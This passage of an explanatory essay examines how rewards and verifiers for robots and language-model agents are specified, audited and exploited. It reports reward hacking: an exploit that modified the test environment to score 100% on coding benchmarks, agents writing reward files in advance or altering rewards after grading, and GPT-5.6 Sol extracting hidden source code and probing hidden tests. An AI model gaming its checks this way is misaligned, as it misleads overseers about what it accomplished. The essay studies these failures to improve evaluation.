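In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to keep appearance out of the reward. Their system, FLORA, finds the gripper, the object and the target in the camera images, tracks points on each in three dimensions, and describes their movement relative to the object. The reward depends on this movement, so a change in the colour of a box matters much less.

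A language model writes a short program that turns these movements into a measure of progress, and an automatic search tunes the program's numbers. Both steps use only five demonstrations and take one to eight hours per task. For each new type of task, a person spends about a minute identifying the relevant objects.

FLORA adds this measure of progress as a potential-based bonus, a form of shaping that Ng and colleagues showed doesn't change which policy is optimal. With the ordinary version, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment loses nearly all the bonus it had received, so it can score no better than one that never picked the object up. Xu and colleagues add a second bonus based on the furthest milestone reached, which a late mistake doesn't erase.

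The test task was opening a box, first in the original scene and then in changed ones. The progress measure was not updated for the changed scenes, but the robot still had to train for 30 minutes in each. Each entry shows successes out of 20 trials. ReWiND is a reward model that learns directly from video.

| Change | Success classifier only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
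| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

In the original scene, ReWiND eventually matched FLORA at opening the box, with 20 successes after 40 minutes of training. Its lower scores in the changed scenes suggest that it had learned a good deal about how the original looked.

Xu and colleagues say that their formula eliminates reward hacking by construction, but this guarantee covers only the bonus. In the real-robot tests, the reward for success is a yes-or-no signal. In the baseline, this signal came from a classifier. If such a classifier accepts a half-open box, the best policy is to leave the box half open, and the bonus can't correct that. FLORA makes the guidance easier to reuse in a new scene, but it still needs a way to detect success.

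FLORA's local bonus penalises moving backwards, even when the robot has to pull a jammed peg partway out of a hole and try again. The demonstrations also need to cover a wide range of positions. In one simulated task, FLORA's ranking of attempts in new positions had a correlation of 0.92 with the simulator's own ranking when the demonstrations covered the full range, but only 0.17 when they covered an eighth of it.

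### Who labels the attempts when robots practise?

Researchers at Google DeepMind went further in removing people from the loop. Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model on demonstrations to choose actions and also to predict the number of steps left. If d is the predicted number of steps, the reward for moving from one observation, o, to the next, o′, is

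r = d(o) − d(o′)

The attempt counts as a success once d falls below a very small threshold. This worked much better than training the model to give a separate yes-or-no answer.

The reward also avoids the problem of the maze robot that earned bonuses for pacing back and forth, because a step backwards now loses as much reward as a step forwards gains. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, a robot five steps from its goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 ≈ 4.1 by going straight there, while pacing forever earns about 0.53 (1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …). This assumes that the model's predictions are right. If it wrongly predicts that some state is one step from success, the robot is rewarded for going there.

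On LanguageTable, a set of block-pushing tasks, adding 10% more robot time for practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The training labels came from the timing of the demonstrations, so nobody had to label each practice attempt. One operator could watch several robots and stop an attempt when something went wrong. People still had to provide the demonstrations, and the part of the system that computes the reward stayed fixed during practice, so practice couldn't correct its errors.

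In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) kept people more closely involved. Their system, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with a policy pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practises a task, and experts sometimes take control to correct a mistake. Each attempt is labelled as a success or failure, and the paper describes the reward feedback as human.

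A second model learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain before success. The system uses its predictions to find out which actions helped. Suppose the model predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot is ten steps ahead of schedule, so its recent actions count as better than expected. If it had dropped the cup and the prediction had risen to 130, it would be 40 steps behind. During training, the policy receives a marker showing whether each action was better than expected. It can later produce the better kind of action when given the "better" marker.

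On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results don't show that a model can judge success by itself, because the learned model estimates progress within an attempt and a person still decides whether the attempt succeeded. More attempts therefore require more labelling, though one label covers an entire attempt at making a coffee.

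### Do recorded videos predict what happens in training?

Testing a judge on recorded videos takes much less work than training a robot with it, so it would be useful if the test results predicted how well the robot learns. *RoboReward* tested this in simulation by taking versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, measuring each version's error on recorded attempts, and then using it to train robots on three tasks. More accurate versions tended to produce better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real arm, the more accurate of two reward models also gave better results. Xu and colleagues likewise report that reward models with better scores on recorded attempts led to faster learning in simulation.

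However, when Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward 8B in a different set of simulated tasks, its rewards didn't produce a useful policy. Neither the original scores, rescaled scores nor a simple cut-off between success and failure gave consistent success. They suggest that a model trained on videos of real robots may not transfer to simulated ones. A low benchmark error is therefore a guide only to situations that resemble the benchmark.

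Which reward looks better also depends on the measure. Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with an ordinary neural network trained on the same five demonstrations. On new successful attempts, the network's progress scores had a correlation of 0.99 with time, compared with 0.97 for the program's. But when the test included failures, the network's ranking of attempts had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, compared with 0.80 for the program's. The network was trained only on successes, so it had learned little about what failure looks like.

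Demo2Reward is an even clearer example, because the judge's average accuracy fell while its rewards became more useful. The last column averages the share of finished clips and the share of unfinished clips that the judge classified correctly.

| Task and instruction | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container, original | 100% | 26.1% | 87% |
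| Can into container, rewritten | 68.8% | 0% | 84% |
| Nut onto square peg, original | 33.3% | 1.4% | 66% |
| Nut onto square peg, rewritten | 6.7% | 0% | 53% |

Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better on both tasks, even though the judge missed most of the clips that showed the nut task completed. False positives evidently did more harm than missed successes. These robots also learned from demonstrations, so they could probably learn from fewer rewards than a robot starting from scratch.

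The zeros in the table are limited evidence because they come from the same three demonstrations per task that the system used to choose the instruction, and every demonstration eventually succeeded. The unfinished clips therefore show a competent robot partway through the task. None shows a failure such as a nut balanced on the edge of the peg or a can lying behind its container. *RoboReward*'s benchmark is broader, but it also consists of demonstrations and tests of ordinary policies. A more demanding test would use attempts by robots that had already trained on the judge's rewards, since those robots may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

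## Do tasks with automatic checks, such as code and proofs, escape the problem?

A language model that solves equations or writes programs produces text, which another program can read without error, whereas checking whether a robot has succeeded requires a camera and software to interpret the image. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on such machine-readable output. The model attempts a problem, a verifier checks the attempt, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the usual checks in mathematics and programming are exact matching against a known answer and unit tests, and the method depends on having a ground truth that a program can verify.

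Tasks with automatic checks can still have both a specification gap and a measurement gap. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and the stored answer is 1/4. If it crosses out the two sixes, it gets 1/4 and earns the full reward, although this method fails on almost every other fraction. The rule rewards only the final answer, so this is a specification gap if people also want sound reasoning. A crude answer-matching program might also reject 0.25, which is correct. This would be a measurement gap, because the rule rewards correct answers and the program marked one wrong.

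### Proofs

A proof checker is about as close to a perfect measure of success as reinforcement learning has. In a formal language such as Lean, a person states a theorem precisely, the model writes a proof, and the checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Only the validity of the steps affects the result, however strange or elegant the proof looks. The checker could contain a bug, and a careless set-up might let a proof add its own axioms, but engineers can look for these faults once and fix them for every theorem.

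The checker can't test whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the author forgets "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and a model rewarded for proofs or disproofs can disprove the statement in one line. The formal language's conventions can also change what a statement means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the identity (a − b) + b = a, which holds in ordinary arithmetic, fails when b is greater than a.

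The same thing happens when people use proofs to verify software. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof of that. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone who understands both the task and the formal language therefore has to read the specification, though this is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

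### Unit tests

Most software has no formal specification, so developers use unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A faulty program can pass these tests. Suppose a program should return the median of a list, and the tests use [1, 3, 5] and [2, 4, 8]. A program that always picks a single middle item passes both, but for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

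Now suppose another test calls the function with an empty list and passes only if the error message is exactly "list is empty". A correct program whose message reads "no values given" fails this test, even though the task never specified the wording.

More tests help against accidental bugs. If a bug affects 1% of possible inputs, 20 tests on random inputs miss it about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and about 300 tests catch it 95% of the time. This calculation no longer holds once training fits the program to the tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes verifiers that graded only a finite sample of cases, so a lookup table with 25 entries was enough to earn the full reward.

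### What the SWE-bench audits found

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to check its repair. The repair must pass tests that the old code failed, as well as others that check whether everything else still works.

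Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions and discarded 68.3% in total. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

OpenAI later audited that smaller set too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, covers the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

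- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of the implementation. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so valid repairs without that function failed.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original fix had dealt with three, and the tests covered all of them.
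- 5.1% had other faults.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway, but a test that requires an unstated name partly measures whether the model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included information about the release that introduced it. In its audit, OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

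OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under human supervision, and five engineers independently reviewed each one.

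| Audit | Tasks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench | 1,699 | 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions; reviewers discarded 68.3% overall |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% had serious faults |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731, with close review of 286 | 27.4% broken according to the agent review, 34.1% according to the engineers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, about 16% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, so the rate among the other 362 could be quite different. We also learn little from studying failures about bad work that the tests accepted, as with the failed grasps that Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed.

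The tests also accept bad work. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found tests accepting wrong repairs in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was tests that check too little. The best models pass 80.3% of that benchmark's tasks, so if 30% of all its tasks are broken, at least 10% must be broken tasks that the models pass. Some of those passes may come from weak tests, and others from memory or a lucky guess.

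An agent can also attack the process that runs the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify. The K2-Horizon team found similar weaknesses in its own training tasks, where an agent could write the reward file in advance or leave a process running that changed the reward after grading. The team removed the agent's administrator rights and sealed the reward directory, and later audits no longer found these exploits.

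### Asking an agent to write the checker

Most tasks people give to agents come without tests. Zhang and colleagues built a system, Veritas, in which an agent writes a verifier for each task. The agent receives the task description and the starting state of the environment, such as its files and database. It also gets a list of the evidence the verifier will have when judging an attempt, a library of rules for fields such as banking and air travel, and nine principles for writing checks. It doesn't see a reference solution, the official tests or any attempt at the task.

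Zhang and colleagues compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of each benchmark's own tests, after removing tasks and attempts on which they found the official verdict unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match and p_e is the share that would match by chance. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts are correct. A verifier that rejects everything agrees with the official verdict 70% of the time, but p_e is also 0.70, so κ is 0. A verifier that passes 30 attempts, 25 of them correct, agrees 90% of the time. Its p_e is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so κ is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76.

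The table uses a stricter version, κ\*, which counts a missing verdict as wrong. The seven comparison agents were ordinary coding agents that used the same language model as Veritas, GLM-5.2, but without Veritas's additions.

| Benchmark | Evidence the verifier reads | Tasks | Range for ordinary agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | Conversation, and database before and after | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
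| SWE-bench Verified | Repaired code | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | Final files | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing | Final files | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas led on all four, but by only 0.03 to 0.08 over the best ordinary agent. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and when they repeated one on τ²-bench, its score changed by 0.08. When they replaced GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent wrote better verifiers than Veritas on the three of these benchmarks where they could compare the two. The ordinary agents' scores varied widely, which is clearer evidence than Veritas's lead that the software around a model affects the quality of its verifiers. Some of the ordinary agents scored badly on Terminal-Bench mainly because they often failed to produce a working verifier.

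When the conversation and the database disagree, Veritas's instructions give priority to the database, because an agent can write "the booking is cancelled" without cancelling anything. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity before handling her request. The researchers took a successful attempt and removed the step that recorded the verification. The conversation still contained the customer's date of birth, so an ordinary agent's verifier passed the attempt. Veritas's verifier rejected it because the database had no record of the verification.

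Most of the verifiers' mistakes were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the damaged ones, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The agent has no correct solution to test its verifier on, so it can't easily notice that a check is too strict. It may also guess at details the task leaves open. In an airline task, one ordinary agent saw no checked bags on any existing basic-economy booking and concluded that these passengers get no free bags. Its verifier then rejected a correct booking with one bag, which the customer's silver membership allowed.

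Extra checks make this worse. If a verifier makes ten checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct attempts, independently of the others, it accepts only about 60% of correct work. The nine principles tell the agent to keep each check as loose as it can. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the agent wrote more checks and κ\* on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

The official verifiers were more often too lenient. The verifiers for 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks accepted an attempt with a small but real mistake, and those for 23 gave full marks for doing nothing. Another benchmark has a data-processing task whose verifier compares only five totals, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

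An overly strict verifier can distort training, even though it seems safer than a lenient one because an agent can't exploit a pass it never gets. If the verifier accepts only solutions that match its author's guess, training will favour that guess over equally good work. Zhang and colleagues have not trained an agent on Veritas's verdicts, and most of the attempts they judged were reference solutions or deliberately damaged versions of them. An agent in training would make a much wider range of mistakes.

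A common first test of a new verifier is to run it on the reference solution and on an empty attempt. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which describes a system for building tasks that diagnose agents' failures, shows how much this test can miss. Over 1,451 rounds of task building, the test rejected 349 candidate tasks, and a reviewer then rejected another 638 that had passed. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work. The test misses such shortcuts because neither a reference solution nor an empty attempt would take them.

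### When no agent can solve a task

A task can look very hard when its verifier rejects every correct answer. The K2-Horizon team found this problem while building 9,220 science tasks from research papers and question-and-answer sites. A coding agent wrote each task along with its verifier and reference solution, and another model attempted the task four times to measure its difficulty. On some tasks, the model scored zero out of four even though its answers were right. The main cause was a mistake that appeared in both the reference solution and the verifier.

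Suppose the task is to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The agent that builds the task makes a sign error and gets −2 and −3, then uses the same calculation in the verifier. The reference solution passes, so the task appears to work, but every model that correctly answers 2 and 3 fails. Substituting −2 into the equation exposes the error, because it gives 4 + 10 + 6 = 20 instead of 0.

The team made this kind of substitution a rule, so an independent check puts the expected answer back into the original problem. The reference solution and the verifier may not share code for deriving the answer. *K2-Horizon* doesn't report how many tasks had the fault, but it also describes a materials-science task on which all four failures were genuine, because each attempt converted a unit by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying.

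This also limits what a passing reference solution can show. *ProbeAgent* reports that reference solutions passed in all nine audited environments where every agent had failed. Each verifier therefore accepts at least one solution, but a solution could pass because it shares a mistake with the verifier, so the paper also includes a manual audit of environments.

The K2-Horizon team could use the substitution check because it chose only problems with a finite, checkable answer. It excluded proofs, opinions and answers in prose, presumably because its verifiers could not grade them reliably.

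### Three scores for one model

Even when a tester detects every shortcut, someone has to decide how to score them. METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and it reports a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tests include more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

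METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

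| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. Three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four cheat. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. On long tasks, such differences determine the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. A horizon of 270 hours is also far longer than any task in the test.

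None of the three rules shows how well the model could have done without cheating. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability, because some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

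### Rubrics for work that no program can check

No unit test can determine whether medical advice is sound, complete and clear. Developers increasingly use rubrics for such work. A rubric lists criteria for one particular question, and a language model acts as the grader, deciding which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

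where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. An answer that meets one of each kind except the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

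Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model did best when the grader was given the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, which avoids fixed weights. The table compares several ways of producing that rating in training.

| What the grader saw in training | HealthBench score |
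|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, especially when their author had a good answer to work from. In a separate experiment, training with science rubrics raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training with direct ratings. This gain is more reassuring than the one on HealthBench, because scoring multiple-choice answers doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final ones, so part of the improvement could come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

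Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models from different companies check the results. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit but all three checkers rejected.

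| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong new credits, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score during medical training | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria. Errors became much more common among the credits gained during training, because training favoured answers that triggered them. GPT-4o-mini often accepted an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

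Using a stronger grader reduced the measurement gap, but the specification gap remained. Language-model judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while those without the rubrics preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the judges as a stronger reference rather than as the truth, though the judges agreed with human graders about as much as people agreed with each other.

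*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In training, a model can learn to exploit a bias, such as a preference for long answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step to make this harder. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

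Dropping criteria from a rubric doesn't add one that its author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead describes a method for repairing defective rubrics before training begins. When part of a task has a checkable answer, developers can also check that part exactly and use a rubric only for the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than either alone.

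## Does reward specification get harder as agents become more general?

A unit test checks one program and a rubric covers one question, but a general agent may take on hundreds of different tasks in a day, many of which have neither. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, Dewey (2014) argued that as agents become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards becomes both harder and more important.

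Rewards become more important as agents become more general. A bad reward for the pouring robot wastes some water, while a similar flaw in an agent that runs a company's accounts could ruin the company. Rewards might also become harder to design, for several possible reasons.

### Tasks, actions and supervision

People have to specify more tasks for a more general agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that real tasks, from answering emails to running a business, don't come with a reward function. A household robot that does 200 jobs needs 200 definitions of success. It also needs priorities, because 200 jobs make 19,900 pairs and some of them will conflict. For example, tidying the living room might mean breaking up a half-finished jigsaw. The more varied the robot's work, the more often it will encounter something its designers didn't consider, like the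 lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

A general agent also has more ways to affect its own reward. Suppose each course of action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the instrument that measures success. If an agent has 100 options, there is about a 1% chance that at least one would fool the instrument. With 10,000 options the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is more than 99.99%. Designers can forbid some actions, but *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that constraints that are too tight determine most of what the agent does, while constraints that are too loose may allow destructive or unpredictable behaviour. The right balance depends on the problem and probably has to come from outside the agent.

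Fewer people watch an agent's work when it acts more autonomously. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and makes the same harmful mistake in one of every 500. A person who checks 20 random tasks a day will find the mistake about once every 25 days, and in that time the agent will have made it about 50 times. Designers who tune rewards by trial and error depend on noticing such mistakes.

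An agent can become extremely skilled without any of these problems. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, far surpassed human players, but its reward remained trivial to specify because the rules define a win and no legal move can change what counts as one. The difficulty comes from handling a wide range of tasks and from acting in the real world.

Recent technology has also eased one of these problems, because a single vision-language model can judge many tasks. But another has become worse now that coding agents can reach the files that hold their scores, which is hard for a robot arm to do.

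### When the agent knows more than its supervisor

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), asked whether the problem would remain even with an excellent supervisor. He imagined an agent, A, that does a task and receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on a transcript of what it did. The evaluation can use unlimited help from a supervisor, H, who is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The challenge is to design the evaluation so that A earns the most reward by making good decisions too.

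The simplest approach is direct supervision, in which H scores the transcript. This works if H knows everything A knows about how good the work is. Let V be the true value of the work. By a standard rule of probability,

E[ E[V | what H knows] | what A knows ] = E[V | what A knows]

The left side is the score A expects from H, and the right side is what A expects the work to be worth. When they are equal, A can raise its expected score only by doing work it expects to be better.

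The equation can fail when the agent, A, knows something that the supervisor, H, doesn't. In Christiano's example, an agent asked to draw a picture copies an existing one with some changes. Suppose an original picture is worth 1, a copy is worth 0, and H thinks that 5% of pictures like this one are copies. H then gives A a reward of 0.95, even though A knows the picture is a copy. A needed to look at only one picture to make the copy, but H would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying. So even a much smarter supervisor can be at a disadvantage, because the agent knows how it produced its work.

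H could look at how A made the picture. If part of A's network selected a particular painting to look at, H can check that painting. Checking is much harder if A memorised the painting during training. Christiano suggests also training A to explain its work, for instance by pointing out which training images its picture resembles. But this can conflict with training A to score well, because a helpful explanation can lower its score.

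Records of an agent's actions can supply some of the missing information. For example, METR couldn't have known from the final answers alone that GPT-5.6 Sol had found one of those answers in hidden source code.

Another approach is imitation, in which A learns to behave like H. Christiano illustrates the difficulty with a tower of blocks. H stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stands 99% of the time. A is clumsier, and its towers always fall if it works quickly. A should therefore work slowly, but the closest it can come to H's behaviour may be to stack quickly and fail, because H sometimes fails but never works slowly. H could demonstrate a slower method, but finding one that suits A may be harder than building the tower. Imitation doesn't solve the copying problem either. If A learns through a generative adversarial network, the network that compares A's pictures with H's may be unable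 to detect a copy.

The last approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from H's behaviour what reward H seems to be maximising, then trains A on that reward. If H always builds a perfect tower, however, H's behaviour gives no evidence about whether a tall, unstable tower is better than a short, stable one. Asking H questions would help. But a learned reward that scores A's transcripts can miss a copied picture for the same reason H could under direct supervision.

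Christiano thought people were unlikely to be able to train reliably beneficial reinforcement learning agents without solving these problems, though he was optimistic about solving them. His argument shows that a smarter supervisor isn't always enough, but it doesn't show how often the missing information matters. For example, it doesn't matter when the supervisor only needs to know whether the tower is standing, which they can see by looking.

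### Learning without a task reward

If rewards are hard to specify, an agent might do most of its learning without them. Levine (2021), in *Understanding the World Through Action*, observes that machine learning has worked best with large models and large, varied datasets, so anything that requires human effort tends to become a bottleneck. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person has to specify each task. Levine proposes that agents instead learn to bring about any outcome they can.

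The most direct version trains a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), which chooses an action a from the current state s and a goal g. Suppose a robot tries to put a cup on a shelf and accidentally leaves it on the table. The attempt still shows how to put a cup on the table, so software can relabel it with that outcome as the goal and use it as a successful example. Nobody has to judge the attempt, because the outcome is whatever the robot's sensors recorded at the end.

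In Levine's hypothetical example, a robot does jobs for its user and spends its spare time imagining other outcomes and practising them. A company may not want the robot to practise with a customer's crockery, so the robot could instead learn from recordings of its ordinary work, using offline reinforcement learning, which trains on existing data. Levine expects an agent that can reach many outcomes to learn a lot about cause and effect, and he thinks the same idea could apply to systems such as self-driving cars and inventory management.

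Levine himself points out that reaching goals doesn't cover every task. For example, no single final position describes patrolling three doors all night. A robot whose goal is to be at one of the doors will go there and stay. The policy's general skills might still make it quick to train on the patrol, but someone would have to write a reward for patrolling. Levine leaves open whether a more universal objective could remove this limit.

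The user still has to choose a goal, and if the goal is an image, the robot could manipulate its camera's view to match it without doing what the user intended.

Offline learning is also hard to evaluate because researchers have to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, as with the untried sepsis treatments. In supervised learning, they can choose a model's settings by checking its answers on data they held back. Levine notes that offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent, so researchers need better ways to evaluate the result. His proposal could greatly reduce the number of rewards people write during training, but they still have to say what they want the agent to do and check whether it did it.

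### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver and colleagues, argues that an agent learning to maximise reward by trial and error could develop most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence, including language and social intelligence, and that powerful reinforcement learning agents could therefore lead to artificial general intelligence. If this is right, some reward is sufficient to produce intelligence, but people may still be unable to find a reward that produces the behaviour they want.

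An agent rewarded for a company's profits might have to learn to plan, negotiate and write well. Profit is fairly easy to measure, so a reward that makes the agent intelligent could be easy to provide. But the agent might also learn to commit fraud whenever fraud increases profits. To reward only honest profit, designers would need a way to detect fraud by an agent that has become good at hiding it.

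Much of the criticism is about which abilities a reward can produce. Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asks whether any environment gives agents an incentive to design other reinforcement learning agents. People can design such agents, so a general intelligence should be able to too. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* describes another reply, "Scalar Reward is Not Enough", which favours rewards with several numbers, each for a different aspect of progress. These can preserve information that one total would hide, but someone still has to measure each aspect and decide what to do when they conflict.

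Human social instincts may be an example of a reward that exists but that no one can write down. In *Reward Function Design*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes treats them as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. He studies how these instincts work but doesn't yet have a complete explanation. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, published in December 2025, he calls for more researchers to work on reward functions of this kind.

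### Rewards from signals in the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a way to obtain rewards for general agents in their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, and they note that many measurements in the world could serve as rewards, such as costs, exam results, sales, energy use and likes. A single measurement can't express everything a user might ask for, so their system would choose and combine several.

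In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might depend on exam results. In the simplest version, the reward would be a weighted sum of measurements. The agent would learn to maximise this sum, while the system adjusted the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

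Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan won't work for very capable agents. He points out that an agent could raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the reward is one point per thousand steps plus one per hour of sleep. A day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep scores 16, but if the paint shaker adds 52,000 steps, the same day scores 68.

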